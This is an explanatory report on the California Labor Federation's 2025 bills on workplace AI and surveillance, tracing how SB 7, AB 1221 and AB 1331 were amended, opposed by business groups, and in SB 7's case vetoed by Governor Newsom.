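# The California Labor Federation's 2025 bills on AI and workers' rights

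## How the federation assembled and presented its 2025 AI bills

In 2025 the California Federation of Labor Unions, AFL-CIO (the California Labor Federation) sponsored three state bills on software that manages or watches people at work. SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have required a person to check the evidence before an employer used software to discipline or dismiss a worker. AB 1221 and AB 1331 were written to limit workplace surveillance tools (devices and programs that collect data on workers' activities, communications, location or bodies). The Legislature passed SB 7, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. AB 1221 died in committee. AB 1331 stalled in 2025 but became law in September 2026.

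SB 7 dealt with automated decision systems (ADS), California law's term for software that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to make or assist a decision about a person. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2025) gave workplace examples in its analysis of the bill: delivery companies use these systems to plan drivers' routes, shops use them to draw up shifts, and HireVue has sold software that scores job applicants on tone of voice and word choice in video interviews.

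### The federation as sponsor

The federation represents about 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, is a former Assembly member from San Diego. She carried AB 701, a 2021 law that made large warehouses disclose work quotas to their employees and stopped them from counting time spent following health and safety rules as time off task.

In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside organization that proposes and campaigns for it. The author is the legislator who introduces the bill and steers it through the Legislature. A sponsor has no vote, but it writes to the committees, recruits allies and helps settle amendments. *Three bills would protect California workers from AI management*, a CalMatters article on LAist from August 2025, reported that the federation had donated more than $2.1 million to members of the Legislature in the previous year.

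The bills that the California Labor Federation (2024) listed for the previous session already included measures on automation, such as AB 2286, which would have kept human safety operators in heavy driverless trucks, and AB 2602, which covered contracts for the use of a worker's digital likeness. Those two bills each addressed one technology in one kind of work, while the 2025 bills would have applied to public and private employers in almost every industry.

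### How a bill becomes law in California

A bill starts in the house of the legislator who introduces it, the Assembly (AB) or the Senate (SB). Policy committees hear it first, with a published staff analysis and often some negotiation over amendments. If the bill would cost the state money, it goes next to the appropriations committee, which places costly bills on a list called the suspense file and later decides, with little debate, which may proceed. According to LAist, the list includes bills costing more than $50,000, and about two out of three proceed. Those bills go to a vote of the full house, and then the other house repeats the process. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote again before it goes to the governor to sign or veto.

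SB 7 passed both houses of the Legislature. LegiScan's *CA SB7* records a 4–1 vote in the Senate labor committee on April 9, 2025 and an 11–2 vote in the Judiciary Committee on April 29. The bill went onto the Senate suspense file on May 19 and came off it four days later, according to Plural Policy, and the Senate passed it 27–10 on June 2. It also cleared the Assembly's suspense file. The final floor analysis, California Legislature's *Employment* (2025), records that the Assembly passed the bill 45–17 on September 11 and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 28–9 the next day.

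The Legislature works in two-year sessions, so a bill that fails to pass in the first year may have another chance in the second. In *Legislative Update*, Flores (2025) told a state workers' compensation commission that the session that opened on January 6, 2025 would run through the end of August 2026. A bill that is still pending after the first year and available in the second is called a two-year bill. Some two-year bills wait in a committee, and others sit on the inactive file. AB 1331 ended 2025 on the inactive file, which lists bills that have reached the floor but that nobody is calling up for a vote.

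### Three bills, introduced separately

The federation does not appear to have announced the three bills together. Assemblymember Isaac Bryan of Los Angeles introduced AB 1221 on February 21, 2025, and Assemblymember Sade Elhawary, also of Los Angeles, introduced AB 1331 the same month. On March 12, the law firm Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2025 California Legislative Summary* (2025) put AB 1331 first in its list of the ten bills that would matter most to California employers, out of more than 50 employment bills the firm was tracking.

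The introduction date of SB 7 is less clear. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Stockton Democrat who had co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Caucus in Congress, formally introduced the bill on December 2, 2024. His office later announced it as new in an undated press release, *McNerney Introduces the 'No Robo Bosses Act' to Ensure Human Oversight*, which gives the day of introduction as "Thursday". Government Technology places the release in March, and McNerney amended the bill on Thursday, March 6. Most likely, the December text was a "spot" bill, a placeholder that a legislator files early and fills in later, and the public launch came with the March amendments.

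The three legislators supported one another's bills. Bryan and Elhawary were coauthors of SB 7. California Legislature's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2025), the text of AB 1221, lists McNerney and Elhawary as coauthors, along with Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal. SB 7 and AB 1221 also appear to have been drafted together. Both required employers to notify workers 30 days before introducing a new tool and set a civil penalty of $500 per violation. They also listed nearly the same evidence that a human reviewer might consult: managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and peer reviews.

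Committee analyses name the federation as sponsor of SB 7 and AB 1331, and CalMatters grouped AB 1221 with them as three federation-backed bills. By the summer, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council as co-sponsor of SB 7.

SB 7 got most of the attention. In May the federation and the State Building and Construction Trades Council held a lobbying conference in Sacramento for union members. *LA Labor Takes the Fight to the State Legislature* (2025), an account by the Los Angeles labor federation (LA Fed), lists SB 7 among the bills the delegates promoted but mentions neither of the surveillance bills.

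### Related bills outside the package

Several bills from outside the federation's program covered similar ground that year. The largest was AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have regulated both the companies that develop automated decision systems and those that use them, and it covered employment, housing, education, health care, credit and criminal justice. Developers would have had to evaluate their systems' performance, and people subject to a decision would have had rights to disclosure, to opt out and to appeal. Bauer-Kahan had withdrawn a similar bill in 2024 after amendments limited it to employment. CalMatters discussed AB 1018 at length alongside the federation's three bills but did not report that the federation had any role in it. At the end of 2025 the bill was on the Senate's inactive file, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection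 Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025).

SB 238, by Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas, took a lighter approach to surveillance. It would have required employers to send the state's Department of Industrial Relations a yearly notice of every surveillance tool they used, including who made it, what it collected and who would see the data. The department would have published the notices. The bill was still pending in the Assembly privacy committee at the end of 2025. The committee summaries do not list the federation as a sponsor.

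The case for including SB 366, another Smallwood-Cuevas bill, is even weaker. The Senate labor committee's staff did not list it among legislation related to SB 7, and the Assembly privacy committee's summary of the year does not include it either.

### Guardrails rather than a ban

McNerney and Gonzalez presented SB 7 as a way to keep a person in charge. "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around," McNerney said in the March release. He added that the bill would set up guardrails and would not prohibit automated systems at work. Gonzalez said that a worker who was afraid of injury, needed the bathroom, or was called away by an emergency should not have to answer to a "robot boss". In its letter to the Senate labor committee, the federation called technology a powerful tool for both workers and managers, provided that guardrails were in place.

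That was a fair account of the overall design, since employers could have kept using automated systems under all three bills. But the bills also banned particular practices. The March version of SB 7 prohibited any ADS that predicted a worker's behavior, beliefs or emotional state, and AB 1221 prohibited surveillance tools that used gait or emotion recognition. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 7's rule against relying "primarily" on software in hiring would effectively ban résumé filters.

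Supporters described SB 7 more narrowly as the bill shrank. In March, McNerney's office promised human oversight of hiring, promotion, discipline and termination. On October 3, supporters sent Newsom a letter asking him to sign the bill. *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), hosted by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), no longer promises oversight of hiring and promotion, but still promises it for discipline, firing and deactivation, which means cutting off a worker's access to the app or platform that assigns the work. The letter also repeats that the bill "does not ban the use of ADS".

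The main argument for the surveillance bills was privacy. Elhawary argued that employers' monitoring had fallen hardest on women and on low-income, minority, immigrant and LGBTQ+ workers, and that people needed some part of the day when they could hold a personal conversation unobserved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Workplace surveillance* (2025) quotes a joint letter in which the federation and its allies said AB 1331 would let workers "rest, talk, eat, and organize without the boss watching". They described the bill's ban on sound recording and AI in break-room cameras as a protection against union busting. The federation therefore also had an institutional stake in the bill, because people who think their employer is listening are harder to organize.

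### Where the figures came from

Supporters relied on two numbers in particular. The first appears in McNerney's March release, which cites "recent estimates" of more than 550 "bossware" products on the market. The release linked to a list of companies, and the number matches the *Bossware and Employment Tech Database*, which the labor group Coworker.org published in November 2021. The estimate was therefore more than three years old when McNerney used it.

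The "bossware" label is also loose. Coworker.org described its entries as "labor-focused technology products", covering everything from hiring to productivity monitoring. The database includes ActivTrak, a program that tracks what employees do on their computers, which most people would call bossware. But it also includes a system for running shops without cashiers and a voluntary Covid-19 contact-tracing app from New Mexico State University, and many entries have little to do with automated discipline. The count shows that the market was large and varied, but it doesn't measure how many employers had bought any of these products or how many workers were subject to them.

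The second number is that 40 percent of workers experience "some form of automated task management". The federation attributed it to a 2024 national survey without naming the survey. The number matches the work of Columbia University professor Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, whose report *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) the federation cited by name in its letter for AB 1331. In 2026, he wrote for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, the research group that published the survey, that the 40 percent had reported receiving their schedules or work assignments based at least in part on automated tools.

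That is good evidence that software helps manage many people, but it is little evidence about dismissal, because being scheduled by a program is very different from being fired by one. Respondents also often could not see how the systems they described worked, and Tech Policy Press cautioned that the tools in the survey "may or may not involve AI". That caution matters less for SB 7, because the bill's definition of an ADS also included statistical modeling and data analytics. The federation put more emphasis on the breakdown by race, in which 63 percent of Black workers and 52 percent of Latino workers reported automated management, compared with 35 percent of white workers.

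For AB 1331 the federation used the survey's monitoring results, which were more relevant to that bill. About two-thirds of workers reported at least one form of electronic monitoring. The letter also said that 88 percent of large companies had some form of monitoring. But Hertel-Fernandez surveyed workers, so the figure is presumably the share of workers at large companies who reported being monitored.

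### Job displacement

Fear of losing jobs to AI was common throughout the campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in August that union leaders across the country wanted laws against mass displacement, and that the national AFL-CIO had launched a task force in July to work with state lawmakers on AI bills. McNerney's office said employers were using automated systems to "surveil, manage, and replace workers". The Senate labor committee's staff began their background on SB 7 with the same concern, citing a Pew Research Center estimate that in 2022 about 19 percent of American workers were in jobs whose most important activities AI might replace or assist.

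None of the three bills regulated replacing workers with AI, however. SB 7 dealt with how an employer reached a decision about a particular worker. It would not have stopped an employer from buying software to do a whole department's work and having managers decide on the layoffs in the ordinary way. The surveillance bills had even less to do with replacement. The federation had come closer to protecting jobs themselves in 2024, with its bill to keep a human operator in driverless trucks. Among the other 2025 bills, the closest was Smallwood-Cuevas's SB 442, which proposed that grocery and drug stores with self-checkout keep at least one staffed checkout open. The federation's bill on notice of layoffs came in 2026.

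## SB 7: human review of automated discipline and dismissal

The bill that reached Newsom in September 2025 was much narrower than the one McNerney had announced in March. Amendments had removed most of the ways workers could contest a decision, but the bill still covered almost every employer in California and a very wide range of software. Business groups had objected to both the new rights and the bill's breadth. The amendments mostly addressed the objections to the rights, and Newsom vetoed the bill largely because of its breadth.

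### Who and what the final bill covered

The final text applied to employers of any size, including state agencies, cities, counties and school districts. It defined "worker" to include independent contractors as well as employees, so it covered drivers who get their work through an app. A union contract could waive the law only if it did so explicitly and provided its own protection from algorithmic management.

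Software could count as an ADS even if it only assisted a person's decision, as long as it "materially" affected people. The definition left out spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators and databases. The July version of that list still read "antivirus, software", with a stray comma that, taken literally, exempted software in general.

The notice rules covered discipline, termination and any decision that materially affected a worker's pay, hours, schedule, evaluation, tasks, promotion, training or safety. An employer would therefore have had to give notice of a program that recommended next week's shifts. But the bill required human review only for discipline, termination and deactivation.

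### Notice and prohibited uses

Employers would have had to give affected workers a written notice at least 30 days before first using an ADS. For systems already in use the deadline was April 1, 2026, and new workers had to get the notice within 30 days of being hired. It had to cover:

- the kinds of decision the system might affect
- the categories and sources of data it would use, and how the employer would collect them
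- any factors known to weigh disproportionately on the result
- who created the system
- any quota it set or measured, and what could happen to a worker who missed it

The bill also required employers to keep an up-to-date list of every ADS in use, though the final text did not make them give it to workers. Job applicants got much less information. An employer only had to tell them that it used an ADS in hiring for that position, and could do so in an automatic reply or the job posting.

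The bill prohibited employers from using an ADS to break labor, safety or civil rights law, to infer a worker's protected status (such as religion, disability or sexual orientation), or to profile or punish workers for exercising their legal rights. Employers also could not use an ADS to collect data for a purpose not stated in the notice, or use customer ratings as the only or primary input to an ADS that made employment-related decisions.

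### "Solely" and "primarily"

Under SB 7, an employer could not rely *solely* on an ADS to discipline, terminate or deactivate a worker. If the employer relied *primarily* on the system's output, a human reviewer had to examine that output and compile and review other relevant information, "if any". The March version suggested evidence such as personnel files and peer reviews, and the final text added witness interviews.

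The bill did not define "solely" or "primarily". An employer that treated the software's score as one factor among several could have said that it did not rely primarily on the score, and would then not have owed the worker a review or a notice after the decision.

The review was also fairly weak. The reviewer did not have to be independent of the original decision, and the bill did not require the reviewer to have the power to reverse it. The September 2 draft had called for information "not used by the ADS", but legislators deleted those words three days later, according to the changes marked in CalMatters' *SB 7*, a page that collects the bill's versions. A reviewer could then have relied on the same records that had produced the score.

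### After the decision

If an employer relied primarily on an ADS for a decision, the bill required it to give the worker a second written notice along with the decision. The notice had to name a person to contact, disclose the use of an ADS and explain the worker's right to request data. Once every 12 months, the worker could request a copy of the past year's data that the system had primarily used to make the decision. The employer had to conceal other people's personal information. The bill set no deadline for providing the copy.

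Workers could not sue under the final text. The Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws, could investigate, issue citations, order temporary relief or go to court, and public prosecutors could also bring cases. Earlier versions had set a civil penalty of $500 per violation, but the Senate floor analysis describes the final penalty as a flat $500. Under the March wording, an employer that failed to notify 1,000 workers could have owed $500,000 if each worker had counted as a violation. The flat penalty would have been trivial for a large company, so any real deterrent would have come from the court cases, where the government could seek punitive damages and attorney's fees.

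### A driver's deactivation

Suppose a delivery company's software recommends deactivating a driver because his average customer rating has fallen below the company's cutoff. SB 7 would have covered him even though he is an independent contractor.

The company should already have sent him a notice naming customer ratings as a source of data. More seriously, ratings could not be the system's primary input, so the recommendation would have been unlawful however carefully a manager reviewed it.

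Suppose the company rebuilds the software to give more weight to late and missing deliveries, and it flags the same driver. The company cannot let the program cut him off automatically. If it relies primarily on the program's output, a person has to review the flag and look for other relevant information, such as messages in which the driver reported a locked apartment complex. In the supporters' letter to Newsom, Amazon Flex drivers blamed locked complexes, among other circumstances, for their dismissals. The reviewer would not have to interview the driver, though, and could go ahead if nothing else relevant turned up.

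When the company deactivates him, it must tell him that it used an ADS and give him a person to contact. He can demand a copy of his data for the past 12 months. If the data shows that the software recorded a road closure as a late delivery, he can point this out, but the company does not have to correct the record, hear an appeal or restore his access. He can complain to the Labor Commissioner if the company skipped the review or the notice, and the company may not retaliate.

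Under the July version of SB 7, a disciplined or dismissed worker could have appealed within 30 days to someone who had played no part in the decision. The employer would have had 14 business days to respond and, if the appeal succeeded, 21 business days to correct the decision.

### What the amendments removed

The table compares the final bill with the March text.

| | March 6, 2025 | Final text |
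|---|---|---|
| Decisions needing human review | Hiring, promotion, discipline, termination | Discipline, termination, deactivation |
| Reliance on an ADS | Never "primarily" | Never "solely"; human review if "primarily" |
| Reviewer's task | Investigate independently and find corroborating information | Review the output and any other relevant information |
| Appeal | Yes, for any employment-related decision | No |
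| Workers' data | Right to see and correct it | One copy a year, covering 12 months |
| Predicting workers' behavior | Banned | No general ban |
| Pay based on individual data | Banned unless the employer could justify the difference | No specific rule |
| Lawsuits by workers | Yes | No |
| Civil penalty | $500 per violation | $500 |
| Software vendors | Covered | Not covered |

McNerney cut back the hiring provisions first. The American Staffing Association argued that temp agencies use software to search job boards and the internet for candidates, and can't notify people before finding them. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies gave the example of a company that gets 100 résumés for one job. They said it would have to notify every applicant, and the 99 it rejected could then appeal even though someone else was already doing the job. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's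 analysis, McNerney responded by taking applicants out of most of the bill.

He also dropped a ban on systems that "obtained" sensitive information about workers. The Chamber had pointed out that a résumé sent to the California Democratic Party would probably reveal the applicant's politics. The ban on *inferring* such information stayed, but later amendments removed immigration status, criminal record and credit history from the list of traits.

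Committee staff tied those two changes directly to the objections. The connection to the later cuts is inferred, but those cuts closely match the objections.

The biggest cuts to the bill came on September 2, after the Assembly Appropriations Committee had released it from the suspense file, and they included the right to appeal. Employers had argued that this right conflicted with at-will employment, which generally lets an employer dismiss someone without giving a reason. They also said that a small restaurant whose owner was its only manager would have to hire an outsider to hear appeals. Less than two months before the cuts, in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the bill's sponsors had called the appeal "essential" to prevent confirmation bias.

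The same amendments narrowed the ban from relying "primarily" on an ADS to relying "solely" on one, as the Chamber had asked. The Chamber gave the example of software that detects workers without protective equipment. Under the earlier wording, an employer could not have disciplined anyone until a person had independently confirmed the violation. That was a reasonable complaint about urgent safety problems, but the new wording also weakened the review of ordinary performance scores.

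The ban on predicting workers' behavior was also dropped. Business groups said banks use such predictions to guard against fraud. The sponsors called the practice "pseudo-scientific" and said it could rest on discriminatory assumptions, such as those based on where a worker lives. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff shared the concern about discrimination but thought the definition of prediction was broad enough to cover many systems already in use. A rule against basing pay on workers' individual data was dropped too, after the Chamber asked whether it would stop employers from rewarding top performers.

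On September 5, legislators removed workers' right to sue from the bill. The Chamber had warned that it would bring costly litigation for even the smallest employers. Legislators also removed the right of workers to correct their data. Opponents had argued that a worker could use it to "correct" every record of a late arrival, but a dispute procedure could have dealt with that without removing the right. Legislators forgot to update the notice, which still had to tell workers that they could "access and correct" their data.

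Opponents got only some of the changes they wanted. Local governments had asked for an exemption for public agencies, partly because they already bargain with unions over workplace technology. Businesses wanted the bill to exclude independent contractors and to require notices only for serious decisions such as dismissal. The bill included none of these changes, and the Chamber, TechNet, Uber and the state associations representing counties and special districts remained opposed.

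### What the bill would have cost

The Chamber's coalition cited an estimate by Encina Advisors, a consulting firm, that the bill would cost California businesses more than $1 billion a year in administration. Encina assumed that "a fraction" of employees would appeal or ask for their data. The version that Newsom vetoed had no appeals and allowed one data request a year, so the estimate is a poor guide to its cost.

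When the bill still included appeals, the Labor Commissioner's office expected to spend at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year after that. It said it would need more if it got "more than a few dozen" complaints annually, which legislative staff thought was probably too low a number for a state with nearly 17 million wage and salary workers. The Assembly floor analysis of the September 5 version drops the $603,000 figure and puts enforcement at hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars a year. It also halves an illustrative cost for ten state agencies, from $3 million to $1.5 million a year, by assuming each would hire one extra employee instead of two.

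The sponsors responded to the complaint about paperwork by saying that employers would send one notice when they introduced a system, and further notices only for discipline or dismissal. They also argued that any employer that could afford an ADS could find out what it did. This argument is more convincing for a warehouse company with its own software than for a café that subscribes to a scheduling app. The final bill was easier for the café to comply with because it dropped the requirements to explain the system's logic and to send a new notice after every significant update.

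Critics outside the Chamber's coalition objected to the whole approach. Castro (2025), in *California’s Restrictions on AI in the Workplace Will Hurt Workers*, called the requirements "unnecessary barriers" that would hurt workers as well as employers. The technology trade group NetChoice asked Newsom to veto SB 7 and four other bills, arguing in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025) that recent legislation would harm free expression and California's economic competitiveness.

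McNerney continued to argue that the bill set guardrails and did not ban any technology outright. In his statement on the bill's passage, he said it ensured that workers "cannot be fired or disciplined by robo bosses with no human oversight". Gonzalez said, "Bosses should have souls." More than 100 academics also urged Newsom to sign the bill.

In the October 3 letter to Newsom, the federation and its allies cited an unnamed survey in which 20 percent of managers had let AI make final decisions about workers with no human input. That finding was more relevant to SB 7 than the federation's earlier figures on automated task management. But they also wrote that the human reviewer "must also provide corroborating evidence", a requirement that the September amendments had removed.

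### The votes

The official roll call shows that the Assembly voted 45–17 in favor, the same count McNerney's office reported. Eighteen members did not vote. The federation's announcement gave the count as 42–17.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed the Senate 28–9, one vote more than an override requires, but its Assembly vote was nine short of the threshold. LegiScan shows no override vote in either house, and the Senate recorded the veto as sustained on March 2, 2026.

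### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. He agreed that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers in certain cases but gave three reasons for rejecting the bill.

The first was that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He was largely right about the bill's breadth. *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, gave basic scheduling and workflow software as examples of such tools, and a scheduling program could easily have met the bill's definition. The word "materially" would have excluded trivial effects, but the bill did not specify which effects counted as material.

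Newsom was less fair when he added that the bill failed "to directly address incidents of misuse". It would have banned employers from relying solely on software to fire people, inferring their protected status, or profiling them for exercising their rights. These are all specific misuses, even if other laws already prohibited some of them.

Newsom's second reason was that the restrictions were too broad. He gave the example of customer ratings, saying the bill would take away a useful way to reward good employees. Because the rule covered pay as well as dismissal, it would have stopped employers from using software that awarded bonuses mainly on ratings. But Newsom overstated this when he said the bill banned the practice "altogether". Software could still have used ratings as a secondary input, and a manager could have read them and awarded the bonus without an ADS. A ban limited to discipline,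 termination and deactivation would have protected the driver in the earlier example and answered Newsom's objection.

Newsom's third reason was that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency "partially covered" automated discipline and dismissal, and that the state should see how well they worked before passing another law. The law firm Mintz noted in *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) that he did not explain how much the rules covered.

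The agency finalized the rules in September 2025, and businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about employees and contractors, including dismissal. A business must give notice before using the technology and explain on request how it reached a decision. It must also let people opt out or, as one alternative, let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules could give a worker fired entirely by software the appeal that was removed from SB 7.

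But the privacy rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can avoid them if a person who understands the output considers it along with other information and has the authority to change the result. SB 7 also covered software that merely assisted a manager. The privacy rules do not cover government agencies or many small businesses, and they do not ban firing by software alone. So "partially" was accurate. The bill's drafters had expected the overlap, since SB 7 stated that businesses under the privacy law would still have to follow the agency's rules.

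A second set of state rules, which Newsom did not mention, took effect on October 1, 2025. These rules, from California's Civil Rights Council, made clear that employment discrimination law applies to automated systems and required employers to keep related records for four years. McNerney's repeated claim that there were "no safeguards" was too strong by the time Newsom acted. The rules would help a driver whose ratings reflected customers' racial bias, but not a driver harmed by a software error unrelated to discrimination, such as misreading a traffic jam.

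The federation had addressed the bill's breadth in its letter ten days before the veto, arguing that SB 7 required human oversight only for the decisions that "impact workers most" and that employers were adopting the technology faster than governments were regulating it. This was a good argument on human review, which the final bill had confined to discipline and dismissal, but it did not resolve Newsom's complaint about notices, which still covered everything from shift schedules to training.

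## AB 1221 and AB 1331: limits on workplace surveillance

The federation's other two bills dealt with workplace monitoring, which supplies much of the data for the software-assisted decisions that SB 7 covered. AB 1221 would have limited which surveillance tools employers could use and what they could do with the information they collected. AB 1331, in its 2025 form, would have limited where and when employers could watch people.

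Both bills would have affected warehouse workers who carry handheld scanners. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *AB 1221 (Bryan)* (2025), describes documents in which Amazon workers reported that the company used such scanners to count their time "off task". The count included bathroom trips, and 120 minutes in a day could get someone fired. AB 1221 would have required employers to tell a worker what the scanner recorded, and would have barred them from relying primarily on that record to fire her. AB 1331 would have let her leave the scanner outside the bathroom. But the scanner would still have shown a gap in her work, and neither bill clearly prohibited employers from counting it.

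Both bills defined a surveillance tool so broadly that an ordinary security camera counted, and neither exempted small businesses.

### AB 1221: tools and data

Bryan introduced AB 1221 as a placeholder. Its February text made only a "nonsubstantive change" to the state's whistleblower law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1221* (2025), a page that collects the bill's versions and analyses. Bryan replaced the whole text with the surveillance bill on March 28, 2025, five days before its first hearing.

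According to the last text from the California Legislature, dated May 6, employers had to give workers written notice 30 days before introducing a tool. The notice had to describe what data the employer would collect and how often, which places and activities it would monitor, how long it would keep the data and who could see it. It also had to explain why the surveillance was necessary and which employment decisions it would affect. Employers could send the notice by email, but not as part of a message about something else. For tools already in use, notice was due by February 1, 2026.

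The bill banned gait recognition, emotion recognition and the collection of neural data (measurements of activity in the nervous system). It also banned facial recognition, except for unlocking devices or secure areas. Legislative staff gave two examples of the technology that worried supporters. MetLife required call-center workers to install Cogito, an emotion-recognition program. Everseen sells a system that watches how people walk through a shop and flags "suspicious" people, who might include those who walk differently because of a disability.

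Employers also could not use a tool to infer a worker's religion, politics, health, immigration status, credit history or other personal traits, a longer list than the one in SB 7's final text. A separate rule prohibited tools that identified workers engaging in legally protected activity, such as organizing a union. In its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the federation cited Perceptyx, an employee-survey company that had said it could create a "union vulnerability index" of the groups most likely to unionize. The rule was meant for tools like this, but it covered any tool that "identifies" workers engaging in protected activity, whatever the tool's purpose. A lobby camera that happened to film people handing out union leaflets might therefore have been illegal.

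An employer could pass workers' data to a software vendor only under a contract to analyze it. The vendor could not resell the data or any product made from it, and the employer and vendor would each be liable for a breach at the vendor. Police would need a court order to get data from an employer. Other people and agencies could receive the data only for an investigation into a possible violation of state law.

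AB 1221's human review requirement was stronger than the one in SB 7's final text. If surveillance data contributed at all to a decision to discipline or dismiss someone, a person had to investigate and find corroborating or supporting information. The worker then had five business days to ask for the data. The employer had to make any valid correction within 24 hours and change the decision if the corrected data justified it.

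The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors could enforce the bill and its $500 penalty. Workers and their unions could also sue and seek punitive damages. Earlier wording mentioned only damages from an "adverse action", but the May 6 amendments let workers claim damages for any violation, such as a missing notice.

### Employers' objections to AB 1221

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, also opposed both surveillance bills.

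The coalition objected that telling workers the location of cameras meant to catch thieves could defeat the cameras' purpose, and that disclosing who had access to the data could cause problems in a confidential investigation or a lawsuit. AB 1221 also required a new notice after any significant change in how an employer used a tool, so a company that started searching its chat logs after a harassment complaint might have had to announce the search. The privacy committee's staff thought there might be narrow cases in which employers needed to withhold this information, and suggested that Bryan work with opponents on them. The May 6 text contained no exception for such cases.

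The Chamber also objected to the rule against relying "primarily" on surveillance data, as it did to the similar rule in SB 7. If a security camera filmed an employee doing something dangerous, the recording would be the main evidence even after a manager watched it, and the employer would have to look for more. This was one of the coalition's better points, because AB 1221 treated a recording of an act the same way as a productivity score, which is much weaker evidence.

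The limits on sharing data had a similar problem. "Worker data" meant any information that could reasonably be linked to a worker, so an employer might have broken the law by giving a former employee a job reference. According to the CalMatters page, the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff also pointed out that an employer could face enforcement for voluntarily giving police an alibi for a worker. The privacy committee's staff had suggested allowing disclosure when the worker asked for it or consented, but Bryan did not add this to the bill.

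He did answer some of the objections:

- Opponents said that a ban on facial recognition was impractical because employees clock in on phones that use it. The May 6 text added the exception for unlocking devices and secure areas.
- The bill had prohibited any tool that "obtains" information about a worker's personal traits. Bryan limited this to using a tool to infer them.
- The definition of "worker" had included a worker's authorized representative, and opponents feared that outsiders could demand other employees' data. Bryan removed representatives from the definition in April, although they could still request the data behind a disciplinary decision.

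As with SB 7, the Chamber warned of costly lawsuits against small businesses. The Appropriations Committee's staff expected enforcement to cost the Labor Commissioner a significant amount, "potentially in the millions of dollars", partly because privacy was outside the office's usual work on wages and retaliation. State agencies would also have spent more than $150,000 on compliance, with especially high costs for the prison system.

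Supporters had a reasonable answer to the claim that California's consumer privacy law already covered much of this. That law did not cover public employees or people at smaller companies, and the advocacy group Oakland Privacy noted that AB 1221 or a similar bill would have given them their only protection of this kind.

### AB 1331: places and times

California already prohibited employers from recording sound or video of employees in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms without a court order. AB 1331 would have extended this ban to other kinds of monitoring, such as location tracking, and to other places.

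CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) shows that the bill was broad in February 2025. It prohibited monitoring in "private, off-duty areas", including bathrooms, lactation spaces, break rooms, smoking areas and cafeterias. It let employers monitor a worker's home or car only when "strictly necessary", and required them to switch off surveillance tools during breaks and off-duty hours. It also barred them from requiring anyone to have a tracking device implanted.

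Elhawary narrowed most of this over the next six months. In April she replaced the duty to switch tools off with a right for workers to disable them or leave them behind. On June 19 she dropped the right to disable tools, the limits on monitoring homes and cars, and the protection for smoking areas. The same amendments exempted employers that developed aircraft or defense products. The ban on forced implants stayed in the bill through all of the 2025 amendments.

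By September, the bill allowed workers to leave a tracking device behind when going off duty or entering a bathroom, locker room, changing area, lactation space, or employee-only break room or cafeteria. This right did not apply if the law required the worker to stay available during breaks, or if the worker had to use a device, such as a phone, for job communications while off duty. The second exception could have removed much of the off-duty protection, since the bill did not stop employers from imposing that requirement.

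Workers could still carry a badge into a protected area if they needed it to open a locked door. From August 29, employers could also require badges and personal alarms for identification or safety, as long as these did not record sound or use AI. Employers could check a single entry to or exit from a protected area for health and safety reasons, but could not track how often someone went there.

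### Cameras in break rooms and cafeterias

The rules for break rooms and cafeterias changed more than any other part of AB 1331. At first, the bill prohibited all monitoring there, including by security cameras. On May 23, as the bill came off the Assembly's suspense file, amendments allowed video cameras for worker safety. The cameras could not record sound or use AI. The employer had to put up signs and could not watch the footage unless a worker who appeared in it, the police or a court asked for it.

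That last condition would have made some investigations difficult. A worker who had been harassed in front of a break-room camera could request the footage, but until July the bill did not say that the employer could use it. A July 17 amendment let the worker hand it over for an investigation. But if someone stole a bag while its owner was out of the room, the employer still could not check the recording on its own initiative.

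On August 29, the Senate Appropriations Committee removed the limits on watching footage. It also took employee-only break rooms and cafeterias off the list of places where monitoring was banned. Under the amended bill, employers could use video there for any lawful purpose if they put up signs and did not record sound or use AI for monitoring. The amendments addressed the problem with investigations but gave up much of what supporters had wanted. The federation had promised that workers could rest and talk without their employer watching.

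The Chamber's coalition remained opposed. It said the bill would ban AI that detected gunshots, violence or theft in break rooms, and would prohibit sound recording even in an emergency. These were serious objections, because a fight or a shooting could plausibly happen in a break room. Its claim about technology for finding lost children in theme parks was much weaker, because the restriction applied only to rooms for employees.

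On September 4, legislators changed the AI rule again, so that it prohibited only video surveillance enabled by "generative artificial intelligence", the kind of AI that produces text or images. Software that spots fights in video usually classifies images rather than generating them, so the new wording may have permitted it. The ban on recording sound stayed.

The Chamber also complained that any contractor who had ever been on the premises could request footage, no matter who else was in it. The bill stated that workers "may request" footage of themselves, but neither the original text nor the amendments specified when an employer had to provide the footage or how to protect other people's privacy.

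Several police officers' associations also opposed the bill. The August amendments exempted many law enforcement agencies and the September amendments exempted more, but the associations were still listed as opponents afterward.

### Lawsuits and penalties

AB 1331 originally let workers sue for damages, including punitive damages. The Assembly passed the bill with that right on June 5, but Elhawary removed the right two weeks later, before the first Senate committee hearing. After that, only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors could enforce the bill.

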